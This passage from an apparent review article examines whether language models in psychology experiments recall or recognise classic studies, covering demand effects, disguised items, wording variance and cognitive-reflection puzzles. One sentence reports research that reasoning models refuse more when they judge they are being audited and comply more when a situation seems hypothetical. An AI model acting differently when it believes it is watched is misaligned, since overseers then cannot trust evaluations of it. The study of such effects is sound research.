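| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Models inferred relationships from conversation and did not receive labels | 60.7% of groups "balanced" | 34.4% "balanced" |
| Telephone game | No instruction to pass on the message accurately | Message changed slowly | Message changed faster |
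| Following the herd | Group discussion replaced a count of other people's answers | More switching to others' answers | Less switching |
| Growth of a friendship network | Newcomers talked to others and did not see how many friends they had | A few members had very many friends | The same |

Four of the five results changed, but only some of these changes are evidence about whether the models recognised the experiments. In the fake-news and telephone experiments, the original prompt told the models what to do, and they did it. When the researchers reversed the fake-news instruction, telling the models to favour information that contradicted their beliefs, the results were closer to those without an instruction than to the original ones. These two reruns show that instructions affect the results, whether or not a model knows the experiment.

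The experiment on friends and enemies is the best test of recognition. It is based on Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, which holds that groups of three tend towards stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original version, the prompt listed who liked whom and asked the model whether its new opinion of each person would be positive or negative. All the models in the audit identified the experiment's purpose, and they often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning when they played. In the rerun, a model that had befriended two enemies typically remarked that this was awkward and stayed friends with both.

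The rerun changed several things at once, so the researchers also introduced the changes in stages. Having the models interact made almost no difference. Giving them varied personalities was associated with a drop of 14 percentage points in balanced groups, and hiding the experiment's purpose with a drop of 26. The 26-point drop equals the whole difference between the original and the full redesign, which suggests that it includes the 14 points from varied personalities. If so, hiding the purpose accounts for about 12 points, which is substantial but less than half of the total.

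The friendship network is a counterexample, because its result did not depend on the recognisable cues in the original prompt. That prompt showed each newcomer how many friends everyone had, which strongly hints at a well-known theory that popular people attract more friends. When the researchers removed these numbers, the network still developed a few highly connected members, and they could not statistically distinguish the distributions with and without the numbers.

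The researchers chose these five simulations from studies with published code, and each broke at least one of the researchers' own rules about instructions or recognisability. Because the sample is not random, the proportion of results that changed is weak evidence about the other 571.

### Naming the experiment

Bose did the opposite, adding a cue to see whether an effect would appear. In the named version, the prompt told the model which experiment it was in, for example that it was a participant in a replication of Asch's conformity experiment. In the blind version, the prompt presented the same task as routine work, with no psychological vocabulary. Each version used either the canonical content or novel content with the same structure, such as invented business projects or a fictional logistics failure in place of a disease outbreak.

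Bose ran each of the four combinations with no persona, an agreeable persona ("values group harmony highly") and a disagreeable persona ("comfortable disagreeing with others"). The published data contain 41,904 trials.

The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on canonical content with no persona. The human figures are benchmarks Bose took from earlier research.

| Paradigm | Measure | People | Blind | Named |
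|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Share of trials in which the answer follows a wrong majority | about 37% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Framing | Difference in choice of the sure option between gains and losses | about 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Sunk cost | Difference in the share continuing a project after money has been spent on it | about 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

In the conformity experiment, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied. When the experiment was not named, gpt-oss-120B ignored them every time. When it was named, the model followed them more than twice as often as people do, and in 39% of trials on novel content. In its replies, it gave the correct length and then said that it would go along with the group. A model's explanation is weak evidence about how it reached its answer, but these replies at least rule out that it had simply misjudged the lines.

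Naming the experiment did not have this effect on every model. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B conformed in fewer than 1% of trials with or without the name, unless Bose gave them the agreeable persona. With both the name and the persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in nearly half of the canonical trials. This suggests that it was trained on descriptions of Asch's experiment, but that the name alone was not enough to make it reproduce the result.

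The blind result also suggests that a model may be able to recognise an experiment without reproducing its classic result. The blind canonical version kept Asch's lines and unanimous majority and removed only the psychological vocabulary. gpt-oss-120B never conformed in this version. When asked, the six models in the audit recognised studies of conformity and peer influence in 84% of cases, and if gpt-oss-120B is similar, it could probably have identified the blind version. Bose did not test recognition separately, so we cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise the experiment or recognised it and still answered correctly.

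Framing followed a similar pattern. When the prompt named the paradigm, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option in 99.4% of trials framed as gains and 37.5% of trials framed as losses, a difference of 0.62. Without the name, it almost always chose the sure option in both. On novel content, the difference was 0.79 when the prompt named the paradigm.

No combination of name, content and persona produced a sunk-cost effect, the tendency people have to continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it. The effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve combinations and never larger than 0.02 in either direction. The task may have made the right choice too easy, since its description included both the project's poor prospects and the lower cost of abandoning it.

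Psychologists use the minimal-group experiment to show that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are trivial, such as admirers of the painter Klee and admirers of Kandinsky. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two such groups, it often refused. With no persona, it refused 14.4% of the canonical trials when blind and 23.8% when named. For groups with nonsense names and membership by coin toss, however, naming the study reduced refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. Bose suggests that in this case the name made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise. With either persona, the model refused fewer than 5% of trials.

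These refusals make the remaining answers hard to interpret. In the trials it completed in the named canonical version, the model favoured its own group by about 0.22 of the total points, compared with 0.35 in people. Nobody knows how it would have divided the points in the trials it refused. The overall figure would be about −0.07 if it had given everything to the other group in all of those trials, and about 0.41 if it had given everything to its own. The model's overall preference could therefore be anything from slight favouritism towards the other group to stronger favouritism towards its own than people show. Bose's software at first counted the refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies.

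### Demand, or just an instruction?

gpt-oss-120B may treat the word "conformity" in "Asch conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform. The model could instead be a good subject in Orne's sense, which recognises the experiment and gives the researcher the expected result, but that explanation is less simple because it requires the model to infer what the researcher hopes to find.

This explanation is stronger for some paradigms than for others. "Conformity" is an ordinary word that describes the behaviour, so a model could act on it without having learned about Asch's experiments. The word "framing" doesn't specify choosing the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses, so a model can produce that pattern on request only if it has learned the published effect, or at least its general direction. The framing result is therefore good evidence that the model has learned a script,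 even if the name acts as the instruction to follow it.

A single sentence describing a persona can strongly change how these models respond. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models. In gpt-oss-120B, it also reversed the framing effect when the paradigm was named, to −0.32 on canonical content. In a further experiment on returning favours, models given the agreeable persona agreed to a costly request every time and those given the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not the other person had done them a favour first. Bose notes that the wording of the personas overlaps with the behaviour being measured, so the models may have been following instructions.

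The sunk-cost result counts against the idea that any name works as an instruction, because naming that paradigm did nothing. It is equally awkward for the idea that the model always supplies the expected result. One possible reason is that "sunk cost" usually appears in text as the name of a mistake to avoid, so the name might discourage the behaviour. Since the effect was already zero without the name, the data can't show whether it did. (Naming the paradigm also made little difference to anchoring.)

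Bose proposes giving a model the conformity task but telling it that the experiment is about anchoring. Bose had not run this test at the time of the study. If the word "conformity" caused the original result, the model should ignore the group and answer correctly. If being told it was in a psychology experiment was enough, and the model worked out which one from the lines and the unanimous majority, it should still conform.

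The second result would be strong evidence that the model can identify a paradigm and act on it without being given the name. The first would be less decisive, because a model that believed the label and wanted to please the researcher would also have no reason to conform in a study of anchoring. To separate a wish to please from simple instruction-following, a researcher could give the correct name and borrow the statements of de Quidt and colleagues, telling some models that people usually conform in this version of the task and others that they usually do not. A model that treats the name as an instruction should conform in both cases, while one that tries to produce the expected result should conform only when told that people usually do. The model could also treat the stated expectation as an instruction, so the wording would have to describe other participants without telling the model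 what to do.

Any such comparison also needs a check on whether rewording alone changes the answers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) changed only the answer format, from an open question to multiple choice, and this significantly altered the answers of all four models in about half of the behavioural games. A difference between a named and a blind prompt could partly reflect this kind of sensitivity. *The PIMMUR Principles* includes a suitable check for its rerun of the fake-news experiment, in which the researchers rephrased the prompts without changing their meaning. The difference between the original and the rerun was still 16 percentage points, down from 23.

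The evidence that naming a paradigm changes behaviour is also narrow. Bose ran four of the five main paradigms only on gpt-oss-120B, and in the fifth, conformity, the name by itself affected only that model. The difference between an effect that appears only when the paradigm is named and one that never appears may therefore be specific to that model.

### Answers that make a good impression

Participants may also give the answers they think are morally or socially desirable. This differs from trying to confirm the hypothesis because, as de Quidt and colleagues note, the desirable answer may have nothing to do with what the researcher wants. The standard early example in language models is Salecha and colleagues' 2024 report that models show a social desirability bias when they answer personality surveys. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites this study alongside 2025 work on models that adjust their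 answers to social norms.

Han and colleagues' tests of questionnaire scoring showed that models have the knowledge they would need to choose the approved answers. A model that describes itself as kind and emotionally stable may therefore be doing so, and its profile is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The two biases can favour opposite responses, which helps to tell them apart. Following an obviously wrong group is the famous result of Asch's experiment, but it makes a poor impression, so a bias towards making a good impression probably does not explain why gpt-oss-120B conformed. That bias could explain the refusals in the minimal-group experiment, where the expected behaviour is mild discrimination. Merely suspecting a test can also change what models do. According to research that Bose cites, reasoning models refuse more requests when they judge that they are being audited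 and comply with more when they judge that a situation is hypothetical.

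## How are novel and disguised versions built, and what does each rule out?

If a model's human-like answer comes from recall or a script, changing the materials should change the answer. Researchers have tried changes ranging from light rewording to using experiments that became public only after developers had collected the model's training text. Larger changes can rule out more explanations, but they also make it harder to know whether the new version still measures the same thing.

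### Rewording and removing names

The smallest change is to reword an experiment and leave its content alone. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, did this as part of a project in which they rebuilt twelve classic experiments and ran them on ten models. They scored each result by the probability that the model's data and the human data support the same conclusion. If *h* is the probability, given the human data, that the effect exists, and *m* is the same probability given the model's data, then

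agreement = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*).

The twelve experiments have well-established effects, so *h* is usually close to 1 and the agreement is close to *m*. The full version of the score also penalises effects in the wrong direction.

The researchers made paraphrased and anonymised versions of two of the experiments, Joshua Knobe's study of side effects and the trust game. The paraphrased versions changed the wording and sentence structure but kept every name, number and response option. The anonymised versions replaced the names of people, places and institutions with general descriptions. In Knobe's study, most people say that a company chairman intentionally brought about a harmful side effect, but few say so when the side effect is helpful. In the trust game, a player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return.

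| Experiment | Original | Paraphrased | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

These are averages over four models, with three runs each. The largest change was 5.2 percentage points, so the models' agreement with people did not depend much on the exact wording. But the reworded item still has a chairman, a side effect and a question about intention, which identify it as Knobe's. Rewording therefore rules out only the explanation that the model recalls a particular string of words. The model may still be recalling the item's content, following a script or using a strategy that people also use.

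Liu, Shang and colleagues also asked two models whether they could name the authors or the paradigm. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the side-effect study in every run and gpt-oss-120B in only 5% of runs, but both agreed almost perfectly with people (0.998 and 0.997). DeepSeek identified the trust game in 95% of runs and gpt-oss in 65%, but both agreed poorly with people (0.293 and 0.353). The researchers conclude that knowing a study is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing it.

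The trust game supports "not sufficient" well. The evidence for "not necessary" is weaker, because a model could have learned that people blame the chairman without being able to name Knobe. The size of the effect also gives some reason for suspicion. In a later analysis of the same twelve experiments, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of people called the harmful side effect intentional and 23% the helpful one, while the median figures for the models were 95.7% and 0%. A script might produce an exaggerated effect like this, but it could also arise if models make a human-like judgement but vary less than people do.

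Agreement was lowest for strategic games such as the trust game, averaging 0.343, compared with 0.464 for social psychology experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues argue that if the models were relying on memory, they would have scored higher on such famous games. This follows only if the models remembered how people play. Textbooks also give the game-theory solution, which for a selfish player in the trust game is to send nothing. A model that recalled this solution would agree poorly with people.

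### New content with the same structure

A stronger control keeps an experiment's structure but replaces its people, objects and numbers. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) is an early example. It used new garden-path sentences (grammatical sentences that readers tend to misread at first), a new obedience scenario alongside Stanley Milgram's electric-shock experiment, and new general-knowledge questions. The largest model reproduced the human findings on grammar and obedience.

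New items can still have answers that were in the training text, as the general-knowledge questions did. With some newer models, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium.

For conformity, Bose replaced Asch's lines with strings of invented symbols. The share of the effect that survives such a change is

share retained = effect with novel content / effect with canonical content.

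For Llama 3.3 70B, this ratio is 3.8 / 46.2 = 0.08 when the model is told the experiment's name and given an agreeable personality. The table compares it with other cases where the prompt named the experiment.

| Model | Personality | Canonical | Novel | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeable | 10.0% | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Agreeable | 46.2% | 3.8% | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Agreeable | 96.7% | 85.8% | 0.89 |
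| gpt-oss-120B | None | 83.3% | 39.2% | 0.47 |

The Llama models made mistakes on the symbol task in up to 10% of trials even when they answered alone. These mistakes probably don't explain the fall in Llama 3.3 70B's measured conformity, because uncertainty about the answer should make a model more likely to follow the group. Recall therefore remains the likelier explanation. But the remaining 3.8% may be ordinary mistakes rather than conformity.

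The share of an effect retained with novel content is unreliable when the original effect is small. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% confidence intervals are 5.8% to 16.7% for canonical content and 0.7% to 6.7% for novel content. Combining the extremes gives a share anywhere from 0.04 to 1.16, so the estimate of 0.22 is almost uninformative. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B gives 0.03 to 0.24, which is low throughout.

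The share of the effect that a model retains can change with the personality it is assigned. In the two rows for gpt-oss-120B, the materials were the same, but the model kept 89% of the effect with the agreeable personality and 47% without it. A high share rules out recall of the textbook item as the main explanation, but the model may still be following a script or an instruction, since it can follow an instruction to value group harmony as easily with symbols as with lines.

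### Familiar words with a new meaning

Researchers can also keep nearly all the wording of a classic experiment but change its meaning. A model should then change its answer if it responds to the meaning rather than to the familiar wording.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested moral judgements using reworded scenarios. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these, put them into a common format and changed a few words in each, in one case a single letter. Four models and 374 people then rated scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original or the changed scenarios.

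| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Driving *an hour* → *a second* out of one's way to collect a friend | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

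On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the changed versions, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The average change in a scenario's rating was 2.20 points for people, but only 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. Centaur, a version of that Llama model with extra training on people's answers in psychology experiments, did little better, at 1.25.

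The high agreement on the original scenarios was therefore poor evidence that these models judged actions as people do, but they had not necessarily memorised the ratings. They may have learned that sentences about shaming elders usually describe bad behaviour and failed to detect the change, or treated "shave" as a misprint. The instructions said that odd wording was not an error, but the models also received example scenarios with ratings, which may have encouraged them to judge by resemblance. All four models are now old, and a newer one may handle the altered wording better. That would rule out simple word matching, but the model could still have learned the moral judgements themselves from text.

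### Generating items by program

A single rewritten scenario may be unusual, so researchers also write templates and have a program fill in the details. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests of 30 biases and gave them to 20 models. Every model showed a bias on some tests. For two of the biases, the average effect was the opposite of the human one, which we would not expect if the models were recalling the published result. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, generated prompts from 220 scenarios written with psychologists and ran them on 45 models. The models gave biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

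When a program generates many fresh items from a template, it is very unlikely that each one appeared with its answer in a model's training text. The program can also produce new items if the old ones leak into training text. But all the items from one template share a structure, and a model that recognises it can apply the same procedure to them all.

The number of items can also exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Suppose that *k* items come from one template and that the correlation between a model's answers to any two of them is *r*. They carry about as much information as

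*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent items. With *k* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.5, that is about two. Adding templates helps much more than filling in the same one again.

### Experiments the model cannot have read about

A model cannot recall a result that was not public when its developers collected the training text. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They worked with an archive of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 how various Americans would respond to the materials in each condition, and calculated the effects from these simulated responses.

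The calculated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation remained high for studies not published or posted by the model's cutoff date, so recall of the results cannot explain the match. But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. In a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but similar to those of expert forecasters.

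Using unpublished studies rules out recall of both the items and the results, which none of the other controls can guarantee. It doesn't rule out general knowledge of how people respond to persuasive messages, which a model can use much like a script. The control also stops working for later models, whose training text includes those studies.

Predicting a result is also different from taking part in the experiment. Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 how other people would respond. A model, like a human forecaster, can correctly predict that an advertisement will persuade voters without being persuaded by it. The same caution applies to Aher and colleagues, because their prompts asked the model to complete a record of what a named person, such as "Ms. Olson", did in the experiment.

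A model can also simulate behaviour realistically but fail to predict the outcome when asked. In *Automated Social Science*, as summarised by The Living Library, models acting as bidders in simulated auctions produced results close to those of auction theory, but the model was inaccurate when asked directly to predict the final prices.

This suggests a useful way to run an unpublished experiment with two copies of the model. One takes part without being asked about other people, and the other predicts what people will do. If the participant shows the human effect but the forecaster cannot predict it, the participant is much less likely to be following a script. If the forecaster predicts the effect but the participant does not show it, the model has the relevant knowledge but does not act on it. If both match people, the result is ambiguous, because either a script or a shared strategy would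 produce it.

### When new content changes the question

A new version of an experiment can remove an effect for reasons unrelated to memory, or create one that people would not show. In Bose's anchoring experiment, for example, the novel items were about the prices of invented commodities. The model had no information about these prices except the anchor, so relying on it may have been sensible. Using invented commodities ruled out memorised answers, but it also removed the partial knowledge that people bring to an anchoring question.

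New sentences can also differ in how predictable their wording is, as in the example of the steel ball and the vase. Trott and colleagues recommend measuring predictability with a language model, then either matching it across conditions when writing the items or correcting for the difference in the analysis.

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) identifies a problem that disguise can make worse. Participants usually do not know the other conditions, and researchers tend to keep models equally uninformed. But when a prompt changes one detail, a model may also change its assumptions about details the prompt leaves out. If one prompt offers a drink for $2 and another offers it for $6, the model may assume that the expensive drink is sold in a hotel, or that every other shop has raised its prices too. Any difference in its answers then reflects both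 the price and the assumed circumstances.

Gui and Toubia compared simulated demand with a real experiment on 40 products and found that this problem can produce implausible results. Specifying the missing details does not fully solve it, because the model may then give those details more weight than a shopper would. They recommend telling the model how the experiment is designed.

Describing the conditions in full conflicts with the purpose of a disguise, because it could reveal the hypothesis as clearly as naming the paradigm, which was enough to make gpt-oss-120B conform. A compromise might be to say that the price was drawn at random from a list, without mentioning a paradigm or an expected result. The model would then have no reason to infer anything from the price, but it might still identify the prompt as an experiment, so the researcher would need to check whether it did.

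### How wording can hide an effect

Even harmless changes in wording can shift a model's answers by more than the effect under study. Pagliaro's 2026 study of eleven biases in eight models, which Bose summarises, separated the uncertainty due to the limited number of trials from that due to the wording of the prompt. Wording was the larger source for most of the biases. Many effects were statistically significant when Pagliaro analysed individual trials, but failed a stricter test of whether they held across different wordings.

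The reason is that repeating a prompt does not average out the peculiarities of its wording. Suppose that a researcher uses *V* wordings with *n* trials each. Let *w* be the standard deviation of the effect between wordings and *t* the standard deviation between trials. The standard error of the average effect is then

√(*w*²/*V* + *t*²/(*Vn*)).

More trials per wording reduce only the second term. Suppose that *w* = 0.15, *t* = 0.5 and the true effect is 0.10.

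| Wordings | Trials per wording | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.075 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.034 |

An experiment with only four wordings would usually miss this effect, even with 40,000 trials. With 400 trials spread over 40 wordings, the effect is almost three times its standard error.

The agreement scores of Liu, Shang and colleagues are also sensitive to wording. In their later analysis, they reworded the instructions and the description of the participant in two ways without changing the information. DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 1.3 percentage points on an anchoring experiment but by 13.3 on a study of students' attitudes to campus drinking. The drop of at most 5.2 points after paraphrasing or anonymising is well below the 13.3-point variation, though the comparison is rough because the 5.2 is an average over four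 models and the 13.3 comes from one.

The same reasoning applies to scenarios, so a claim about novel content in general needs many stories. Bose used only one pair for framing.

### Why people should take the new version too

Liu, Shang and colleagues changed only the wording because a deeper change would have made the published human results useless for comparison. Researchers who change more than that need new human data.

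The last scenario in the table from Schröder and colleagues shows why. People rated driving a second out of one's way for a friend almost the same as driving an hour, and GPT-4o-mini gave both the same rating. Without the human ratings, a researcher might have counted the model's answer as a failure, because driving a second seems much less generous.

Comparison with people can also reverse how we interpret the share of an effect that a model retains. If the effect in people halves when the content changes, a model whose effect also halves is behaving as it would if it shared their strategy, while a model that retains the full effect is not.

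Some items on which people show no effect are worth including. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which Cui, Li and Zhou ran 156 published experiments on language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model that shows an effect wherever a prompt seems to invite one will replicate many findings, so its successes are weak evidence that it uses the same strategy as people.

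### A worked disguise

The classic framing problem is worth disguising because its story and numbers are famous. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, 72% of people chose the sure option when the problem described lives saved, and 22% chose it when the problem described deaths. The effect is the difference, 0.50. The table compares a condensed version of the problem with a disguised one written for this purpose.

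| Part | Canonical version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Officials must choose one of two programmes. | The roof of our records store is leaking, and all 870 boxes are at risk. Two firms can come today. Which should I book? |
| Sure option, as a gain | 200 people will be saved. | With Harlow, 290 boxes will be saved. |
| Gamble, as a gain | There is a 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will. | With Penrose, there's a one in three chance that all 870 will be saved, and otherwise none will. |
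| Sure option, as a loss | 400 people will die. | With Harlow, 580 boxes will be ruined. |
| Gamble, as a loss | There is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will. | With Penrose, there's a one in three chance that none will be ruined, and otherwise all 870 will. |

The disguised version changes the story, the numbers, the names of the options and the apparent purpose of the question. The odds stay the same, and the two options are still equal on average, since a third of 870 is 290. The gain and loss versions still describe the same outcomes.

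It also keeps the sure option incomplete, mentioning only the boxes that will be saved or only those that will be ruined. The "saved" version doesn't add that the other 580 will be ruined, because in people the framing effect shrinks when the sure option states both outcomes. This omission allows the problem that Gui and Toubia describe, since a model may make different assumptions about the other boxes in the two versions. People can do the same, so here the ambiguity is part of what the experiment measures.

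People may show a smaller effect in the new version because boxes matter less than lives, so the researcher should test people on it too. The researcher should also write perhaps twenty other everyday stories, each in several wordings. Each model run should include only one version, with the order and names of the firms assigned at random.

Researchers should then ask separate copies of the model whether the message resembles a known experiment. The copies may well recognise it, because real messages rarely offer a sure result and a gamble of exactly equal value. Changing the odds to two in five would make the two values less closely matched, but human participants would need to be given the same odds.

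Different odds may also be necessary because a strong preference for the sure option could hide a modest framing effect. In Bose's unnamed versions, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option in both frames. Liu, Shang and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their models on the original problem. The researcher can improve the odds of the gamble until the model chooses it about half the time and then compare the two frames.

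Finally, some messages should make one firm clearly better. If Harlow will save 290 boxes and Penrose will certainly save 600, the model should choose Penrose. It should make the same choice when the message says instead that 580 boxes will be ruined with Harlow and 270 with Penrose. A model that fails this check is not using the numbers, so its answers to the framing problem cannot be compared with those of people who do use them.

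## Do models solve cognitive-reflection and conjunction problems, or recall them?

Psychologists use the cognitive reflection test to measure whether people check an answer that comes to mind easily. Besides the bat-and-ball problem, Frederick's original version has two other questions. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, how long does it take to cover half the lake? The tempting wrong answers, or lures, are 100 minutes and 24 days, and the correct answers are 5 minutes and 47 days.

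Cognitive-reflection and conjunction problems are useful for studying recall because each has one right answer and one well-known wrong answer. A researcher can therefore change a problem and predict what a model would output if it were repeating either of the original answers.

### What the test measures in people

The usual account of the test distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (system 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (system 2). On this account, people who answer "10 cents" have accepted the answer system 1 produced, and people who answer "5 cents" have used system 2 to correct it.

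Cognitive-reflection scores do not cleanly measure reflection. Someone can think hard about the lily-pad problem and still get it wrong, and someone good at mathematics may see the right answer at once. Scores also rise with general cognitive ability.

People who have seen the bat-and-ball problem before may remember the answer, or just that there is a catch, and either would raise their scores without any extra reflection. But people who answered "10 cents" and never learned it was wrong have nothing useful to remember. People who have seen the test may also differ from those who have not, for example because they studied psychology, so a higher score among them does not show that exposure caused it. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) notes that previous exposure may improve people's intuitions, but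 that researchers dispute how large and lasting the effect is.

For language models there is less room for doubt about exposure, because the test is so widely reprinted.

### GPT-3 and the original puzzles

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve short psychology problems, most of them well known. The model answered six correctly and gave the intuitive but wrong answer to all three cognitive-reflection questions. Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like, but this standard was easy to meet because both correct answers and common human mistakes counted as human-like.

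They then made small changes to some of the problems. One was Wason's card selection task, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which is correct. But when the researchers listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. The order of the cards does not affect the correct answer, so GPT-3 had probably not worked out its first answer from the rule. Nor had it simply memorised the positions of the correct cards, which were first and last in the original order, because the first and last cards in the new order were 4 and K.

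Binz and Schulz also changed the bat-and-ball problem to say that the bat costs $1.00 more than *the bat*. GPT-3 still answered $0.10. This is weaker evidence, because the altered question makes no sense and a person might read it as a misprint. Binz and Schulz concluded that they could not tell from such problems whether GPT-3 was reasoning or repeating its training text, and turned to tasks that a program generates trial by trial.

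### New puzzles and the disappearance of the lure

Hagendorff and colleagues avoided the original wording by using 150 new puzzles, 50 modelled on each of the three original questions. They gave the puzzles to ten OpenAI models and 500 people, then excluded 45 people who admitted to using a language model or other outside help, leaving 455. The table shows the results for people and four of the models.

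| | Correct | Lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The new puzzles were about as hard for people as the old ones. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), an earlier version of the article, compares the 38% on the new puzzles with 41% on the old ones in Frederick's study, a difference that could be due to chance.

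The smallest models mostly failed to understand the questions. As the models grew, they began to give the lure (the intuitive but wrong answer), and the largest GPT-3 models gave it in 70% to 90% of cases. A model that gives the lure on a new puzzle cannot be recalling the answer to that puzzle. This is the study's best evidence against simple memorisation, but it doesn't show how GPT-3 produced its answers.

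GPT-3 may have answered the price puzzles by just subtracting one number from the other. Another version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, reports that GPT-3-davinci-003 got every price puzzle right once the researchers removed the phrase "more than". Subtraction gives the correct answer to the reworded puzzles, so a model that always subtracted would also score 100%. Some psychologists similarly attribute the human error to replacing a hard question with an easier one. GPT-3 may therefore have shared part of the human strategy, although people gave the intuitive wrong answer much less often than it did.

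The later models' correct answers are harder to interpret. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out their working, which could explain the improvement. But when the researchers told them to give only the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right.

A further experiment suggests how a model could answer correctly without working through the problem. Before asking each question, the researchers showed GPT-3-davinci-003 solved puzzles of the same type. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the widget type after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the lily-pad type after seven, and from 0% to 78% on the price type after thirty. Each type has a shortcut: repeating the time given in the question for widgets, subtracting one from the total time for lily pads, and halving the difference between the two prices given for the price type. The later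 models might have learned the same shortcuts from puzzles in their training text, but OpenAI has not published enough about that text for anyone to check.

Shortcuts of this kind cannot explain the whole improvement. The study also included 50 questions with a false assumption, such as who designed the Sagrada Família "in Madrid" (it is in Barcelona). GPT-3-davinci-003 identified the error in 18% of them and ChatGPT-4 in 88%. No formula solves these questions, but a model can learn to check premises in general. Ten solved examples raised GPT-3's score to over 64%.

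Avoiding the lure also does not prove that a model has better judgement in general. In a comment that reports no new experiment, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that many human biases are useful rules of thumb, and that removing one means deciding what the right choice would have been. The argument has little force for the bat-and-ball problem, where 5p is always correct. It matters more for framing problems, which may have no agreed right answer and about which a high score on reflection puzzles tells us little.

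### How new are the new puzzles?

In 2024, Yax, Anlló and Palminteri compared how well models and people solved old and new cognitive-reflection puzzles. If a model does worse on the new puzzles but people do not, the model was probably relying on its memory of the old ones.

Yax and colleagues print the original and new problems side by side in their later work on contamination. All the new problems except the one about the scarf and the hat have different answers from the originals. For example, the lily pads become a wildfire that doubles in size every hour and burns a forest in 40 hours, which changes the answer from 47 to 39. In another, a student who is both 15th highest and 15th lowest in a class becomes a runner who is both 100th highest and 100th lowest in a marathon, which changes the answer from 29 to 199. A model that had learned the shortcuts would still solve these problems,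 while reciting the old answers would get them wrong.

Language models are not reliable at writing new puzzles, though they could in principle produce them in large numbers. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write reflection questions that had a single correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and did not copy published items. Only 59 of 256 questions passed at the first attempt. The models then criticised their failed questions and tried again. When a new attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as before in 85% of cases, compared with the 75% expected by chance. Models marketed for their reasoning ability improved no more than the others.

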